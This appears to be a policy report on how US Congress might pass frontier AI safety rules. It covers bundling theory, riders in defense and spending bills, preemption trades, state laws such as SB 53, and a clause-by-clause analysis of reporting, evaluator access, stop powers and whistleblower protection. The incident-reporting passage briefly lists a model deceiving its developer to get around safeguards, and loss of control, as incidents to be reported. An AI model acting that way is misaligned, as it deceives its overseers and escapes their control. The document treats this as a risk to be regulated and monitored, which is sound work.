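Duties that depend on one another belong together in their own bill. Legal authority for the federal AI testing center and protection for whistleblowers each work alone, so they can be attached to an earlier defense or spending bill. The theory of bundling and the record of AI clauses both support this approach, but neither is conclusive.

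### What bundling can do

Measures that would each fail alone can pass when combined into one bill. Câmara and Eguia (2017), in *Slicing and Bundling*, model a legislature in which one proposer decides which bills come to a vote. In their example, each of three voters gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the other two, so each policy fails alone, two votes to one. If the proposer combines two policies, the two voters who each like one of them gain 1 overall, and the bill passes. If she combines all three, every voter loses 1, and nobody votes for the bill.

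The proposer can still get everything by splitting the policies. She writes three bills, each combining half of one policy with half of another, and each passes by two to one because two voters gain half a point from it. All three policies become law, and every voter loses 1 point, the same loss that led them all to reject the single bill. Câmara and Eguia prove that under majority rule the proposer's best set of bills generally leaves a majority no better off than if nothing had passed. They also show that when voters rank the policies in the same order, limiting the proposer to one bill leaves none of them worse off. They read this as an argument for omnibus bills.

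The same arithmetic applies to an AI package. Suppose a legislature has three equal blocs, any two of which can pass a bill. The payoffs in this example are invented.

| Package | Safety bloc | Industry bloc | States' rights bloc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties | +4 | −2 | −1 | Fails, 1–2 |
| Preemption of state laws | −2 | +4 | −5 | Fails, 1–2 |
| Emergency stop power | +1 | −3 | −1 | Fails, 1–2 |
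| Duties and preemption | +2 | +2 | −6 | Passes, 2–1 |
| All three | +3 | −1 | −7 | Fails, 1–2 |
| Duties, preemption and half the stop power | +2.5 | +0.5 | −6.5 | Passes, 2–1 |

If the bill includes the full stop power, the other two clauses, duties and preemption, fail with it. They pass with a weaker stop power, perhaps one with shorter orders. They also pass without any stop power, even though one bloc loses more than the other two gain combined.

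The model assumes that half a policy is worth half as much as the whole, which is doubtful for safety rules. Suppose the duties are worth 4 to the safety bloc with penalties and 1 without them. If negotiators drop the penalties, the bloc's payoff from duties plus preemption falls from +2 to −1, so it should vote against the bill even though the duties remain. Câmara and Eguia leave open the case where policies affect one another's value. The proposer in their model also knows everyone's preferences and faces no amendments, whereas senators in 2025 could delete the ban on state AI laws and keep the rest of the tax bill.

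Bundling can also prevent agreements that would have passed alone. Chen and Eraslan (2013), in *Informational loss in bundled bargaining*, show that when legislators bargain over an ideological question and shared benefits together, they lose the benefits if they can't agree on the question. Legislators may also reveal less about what they want, which can leave the proposer worse off even when the talks succeed. An opinion essay in The New York Times (2025) describes an extreme case in which a committee agrees on 10 of 11 policy areas but votes down all three bills that contain them.

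### A separate frontier bill

Supporters of a stand-alone bill want rules written for the few companies that build the most capable models. The Republican sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a narrow July 2026 bill, argued for uniform national rules that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Bullock argues for a law by pointing to what happens without one. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, and the company got no due process. Bullock expects more cases like this until Congress writes a procedure.

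The main difficulty is getting a vote. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing leaders to schedule one on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Supporters must also choose among rival bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a license before release; and the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside the companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so a merger is conceivable. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican.

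### Clauses in defense and spending bills

Congress has used the defense bill to address mass-casualty risks before. Basumallik and colleagues point to the Nunn–Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons and began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. They also cite the fiscal 2019 act, which effectively stopped the government from using equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. An AI clause in the bill can set rules for the Pentagon and its suppliers every year, even if Congress has not agreed on AI policy in general.

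Its weak point is its reach, because a company that sells nothing to the Pentagon can ignore it. A clause that binds the whole market needs consent from committees that don't help write the defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues also criticize Congress's 2025 wording in Section 1533, which requires the Pentagon to create "governance structures" for AI without defining them and sets no minimum performance for the models it covers.

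A spending bill can supply money and attach conditions to it. For example, Congress could forbid agencies to buy a frontier model whose developer refuses outside testing. This would need no new regulator, and companies that want government customers would have a reason to comply. But the condition would normally lapse with the fiscal year, so its sponsor would have to get it renewed annually. Veto threats have also often succeeded against contested riders.

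### Trading preemption for safety duties

A broad bill can offer industry a single national standard, which it wants, in return for duties it would otherwise resist. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defended this trade in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) by comparing it to the Clean Air Act and the federal law on children's online privacy. Under the framework, state attorneys general could request companies' confidential reports and enforce the federal rules, so enforcement would not depend on the federal government alone.

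Bullock accepts the trade in principle if Congress displaces only state laws on the subjects it regulates. The June draft would have displaced others too. Bullock expects courts applying its preemption clause to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its stated subject, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would have displaced a Texas law against building AI that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Child-safety groups would have lost laws they cared about and received nothing in return.

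The draft would also have blocked the stronger laws that states might pass over the next three years. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate for mandatory federal standards that states could exceed. DLA Piper noted that the House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed the draft within hours of its release.

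By December the trade no longer appeared in the leading bills. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three preempts stronger state laws. Omitting preemption removes the largest source of opposition to the June draft, but also the clause that brought in the industry bloc in the invented example. Sponsors now have to replace that bloc's votes or persuade companies that a predictable federal procedure is worth having without preemption.

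### States first

State legislatures have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has not. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which have requirements on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bullock found that parts of the June federal draft copied California's SB 53 almost word for word.

States have much less capacity to carry out the laws they enact. The Illinois law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write rules for them, and each company pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient with the companies that hire them. In California, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that California's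 choices in carrying it out will matter well beyond the state. States can usefully try out wording, but they are poorly placed to run evaluations that need classified information or scarce technical staff.

### Are riders a legitimate way to make major policy?

Some critics object to riders regardless of their content. Don Wolfensberger, a former staff director of the House Rules Committee, wrote in the Wilson Center's *Omnibus Spending Bills Portend Ominous Consequences* (2006) that days after an omnibus becomes law, reporters find provisions in it that neither chamber had approved, and members learn what they voted for at the same time as their constituents. He thought leaders often disliked this too but gave in to requests to add one more item.

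This objection is strongest against clauses that bind private companies or take power from states. Defense bills routinely tell the Pentagon how to test its own software. ARI opposed putting preemption into the 2026 defense act, then celebrated AI sections it called "buried in the thousands of pages" of the same law. These positions are consistent because the sections it praised governed the military and drew on published drafts, while nobody had published the preemption text. A group that slipped a market-wide stop power into a December omnibus could not make the same defense.

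Supporters of a stop power also have a practical reason to want an open debate. The first emergency order against a leading developer will bring a lawsuit and a lobbying campaign, and officials may hesitate to issue it if Congress never openly agreed to the power. But requiring every clause to pass on its own would let whoever controls the legislative calendar block any clause, and the Fable 5 order shows that the executive branch will act in the meantime with even less debate.

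A reasonable compromise is to introduce the measure as its own bill, hold hearings and a committee vote, and only then look for a larger bill to attach it to. The National AI Initiative Act took roughly this route in 2020. Members still wouldn't vote separately on the measure in the final package, so part of Wolfensberger's complaint would remain.

### One package, clause by clause

The example below combines the July text of the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office summarized it, with the whistleblower and testing-center clauses of the June draft. The committee assignments are a best guess based on how the House and Senate usually divide subjects. "Commerce" means the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee.

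| Clause | Who pays | Committees that must agree | Likely opponent | Best vehicle | Useful alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Whoever falls above the line | Commerce | Companies just above it | The bill with the duties | No |
| Incident reporting | All frontier developers, modestly | Commerce; Homeland Security if reports go there | Companies that fear leaks and lawsuits | Frontier bill; defense bill for contractors | Partly |
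| Evaluator access | The largest developers | Commerce; House Science if a NIST body does the testing | Developers guarding trade secrets | Frontier bill; purchasing condition | Barely |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers | The labor committees | Employers | Its own bill, then any must-pass bill | Yes |
| Authority for the testing center | Taxpayers | House Science, Senate Commerce, Appropriations | Members opposed to new spending | Defense bill for authority, spending bill for money | Yes |
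| Emergency stop power | The company ordered to stop, and its customers | Commerce; Judiciary for court review | Frontier developers | Frontier bill only | Barely |
| Penalties | Violators | Commerce; Judiciary for criminal penalties | The same companies | The bill with the duties | No |

Thresholds determine which developers must comply with a bill's other requirements. The July bill has three tiers. The lowest is set by training computation, the middle covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the highest holds only a few companies. The summary says that the new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds by rule but mentions no power to lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill will miss them until Congress acts.

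Incident reporting is the least burdensome duty to add because state laws already require much of it. The bill's list of incidents includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards. Larger developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to discover. A sponsor who can't get a market-wide duty could seek one for Pentagon contractors, since ARI says the security framework ordered by the 2026 defense act already has to cover incident reporting.

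Evaluator access loses most of its value if a bad evaluation has no consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which the federal center must test models before release but can't block them, and developers may go ahead if the center misses its deadline. Such testing restrains companies only to the extent that the center has enough staff to meet its deadlines. Bullock found a similar gap in the June draft, which penalized a company for failing to hire an evaluator but perhaps not for ignoring one. The July bill partly closes that gap by requiring evaluators to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

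The stop power in turn depends on evaluator access. The secretary must make a written finding before issuing a final order, and the evidence would come mostly from evaluators and incident reports. Without them, a secretary might learn of a danger only from news reports. An order also achieves little if the company can't carry it out. The duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism is in the separate AI Kill Switch Act, so sponsors have already split two clauses that depend on each other.

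A stop power with no supporting clauses would still have some value as a replacement for improvised export controls, because it would give the company a hearing and a route to court.

The July bill would impose fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, even for breaches of the reporting and evaluation duties, and would make willful defiance of an emergency order a crime. Criminal penalties usually bring in the Judiciary committees, so a sponsor in a hurry could leave them out and lose little, because the fines are so large.

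Whistleblower protection can stand alone because an employee can take a warning to any existing agency. How much protection a bill adds depends on its wording. Bullock notes that the June draft protected only people who report violations of federal law, whom California already protects. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, so it would protect someone who reports a risky but legal project.

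The testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute under the Biden administration. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* traces it to an executive order, so a later president could abolish it without Congress's approval. A statute would make that harder. Bullock's strongest argument for federal action also applies here, since technical expertise takes years to build, so the government can't assemble it during a crisis. The clause costs companies nothing, and any duties later placed on them will require an agency that can understand their reports.

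The smallest group of provisions that still works is therefore the definitions, incident reporting, penalties, and an office with staff to receive the reports. Evaluator access and the stop power form a second group that depends on the first. If leaders offer to take only evaluator access, the sponsor faces a hard choice. Bullock thinks even a flawed auditing clause is slightly better than none, but Congress may consider the subject closed after passing one. The offer is clearly bad if it comes with preemption.

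### Drafting advice, and how far to trust it

Sponsors should get the same words into both chambers' bills. Every AI clause that negotiators dropped from the 2026 defense drafts had started in only one chamber. The provision for a committee on advanced AI started in both, and ARI says it helped shape both versions, so an outside group can do some of this work. But several one-chamber clauses also survived, and no rule protects matching text in private negotiations.

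Sign-off from other committees should come months before the final talks. Interviews with staff who assembled spending packages support this, and the 2026 chip measures had to wait for the Senate Banking chairman. But early consent didn't save the December 2024 package, and the interviews come from people who had succeeded in adding provisions.

A clause also needs a named defender who will be in the negotiations or can reach someone who is. Lobbyists often blamed inattention for their failures, and Basumallik and colleagues think that even one interested member of Congress can keep a small mandate alive inside the Pentagon after it passes. The evidence that defenders rescue clauses comes mostly from the defenders themselves. A defender can also still lose to an equally placed opponent, as happened with the 2025 chip clause, which failed despite support from the chairman of the Senate Armed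 Services Committee.

A bill that assigns work should also fund it. Congress gave the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI no staff or budget, and the FRONTIER Act's new office would start with no appropriation. But spending attracts opposition, as probably happened with the national AI research resource. A modest sum in a spending bill, set as a minimum with the words "at least", may do more good than a large authorization.

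Reusing text that has already passed somewhere saves negotiating time. The limits on investment in China became law a year after leaders had accepted an earlier version, and federal drafters took their transparency rules from state wording. But a sponsor who reuses text may also inherit its compromises. SB 53 lets a company comply with a thin document, so a federal copy should add the power to set minimum requirements, as the June draft did.

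Basumallik and colleagues add a simple safeguard, a required briefing to Congress soon after each milestone, like the one in section 1533. A briefing doesn't ensure that an agency does the work well, but it makes a failure to report easier to notice.

### After January 2027

AI is one issue in the contest to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the two candidates to have an AI plan ready on the first day and proposed a select committee on AI. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, responded with a plan to advance bipartisan bills, require independent evaluation and set up a joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Senate Democrats were still debating how to act quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

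This prominence changes the advice about defenders the most. Frontier safety bills now attract attention, so a duty on the leading developers is unlikely to pass unnoticed. Obscurity can still help the testing center's budget or a reporting clause for contractors. Sponsors of larger duties have a better chance of getting a vote on a separate bill than they had in 2025, so they have less justification for hiding those duties in a broad one.

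The Senate arithmetic has changed less. Hickenlooper put the Democrats' likely total at no more than 56 seats, so an ordinary bill would still need at least four Republican votes and President Trump's signature. Must-pass bills will therefore remain useful. One party's control of Congress doesn't necessarily make them rarer. Wolfensberger counted omnibus spending bills in seven of nine years when Republicans ran both chambers, and in two of the last eight years of Democratic control.

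Committee sign-offs need the most care. An outgoing chairman's consent will count for much less in January. Before work on the next defense bill begins, a sponsor should seek agreement from the senior Democrat on each committee, who will often become its chair, and keep the senior Republican's support for the Senate vote. A select or joint committee could help by holding hearings and building expertise, but if it also gains authority over legislation, clauses will need its consent too.

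Distrust of the Commerce Department may become a new obstacle, since all three frontier bills would put a new regulator there. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate the department's dealings with Nvidia (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical of AI safety concerns. Members may want to set firmer deadlines and give the department less discretion than the current texts do.

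Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This makes the duties easier to pass because, if companies comply, a statute requiring audits will add less to their costs, much as the Treasury's existing rules reduced the effect of the investment limits in 2025.

Even within a single bill, rushing some clauses into effect could separate them from others they depend on. Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the secretary would lack most of the bill's new means of finding such models.
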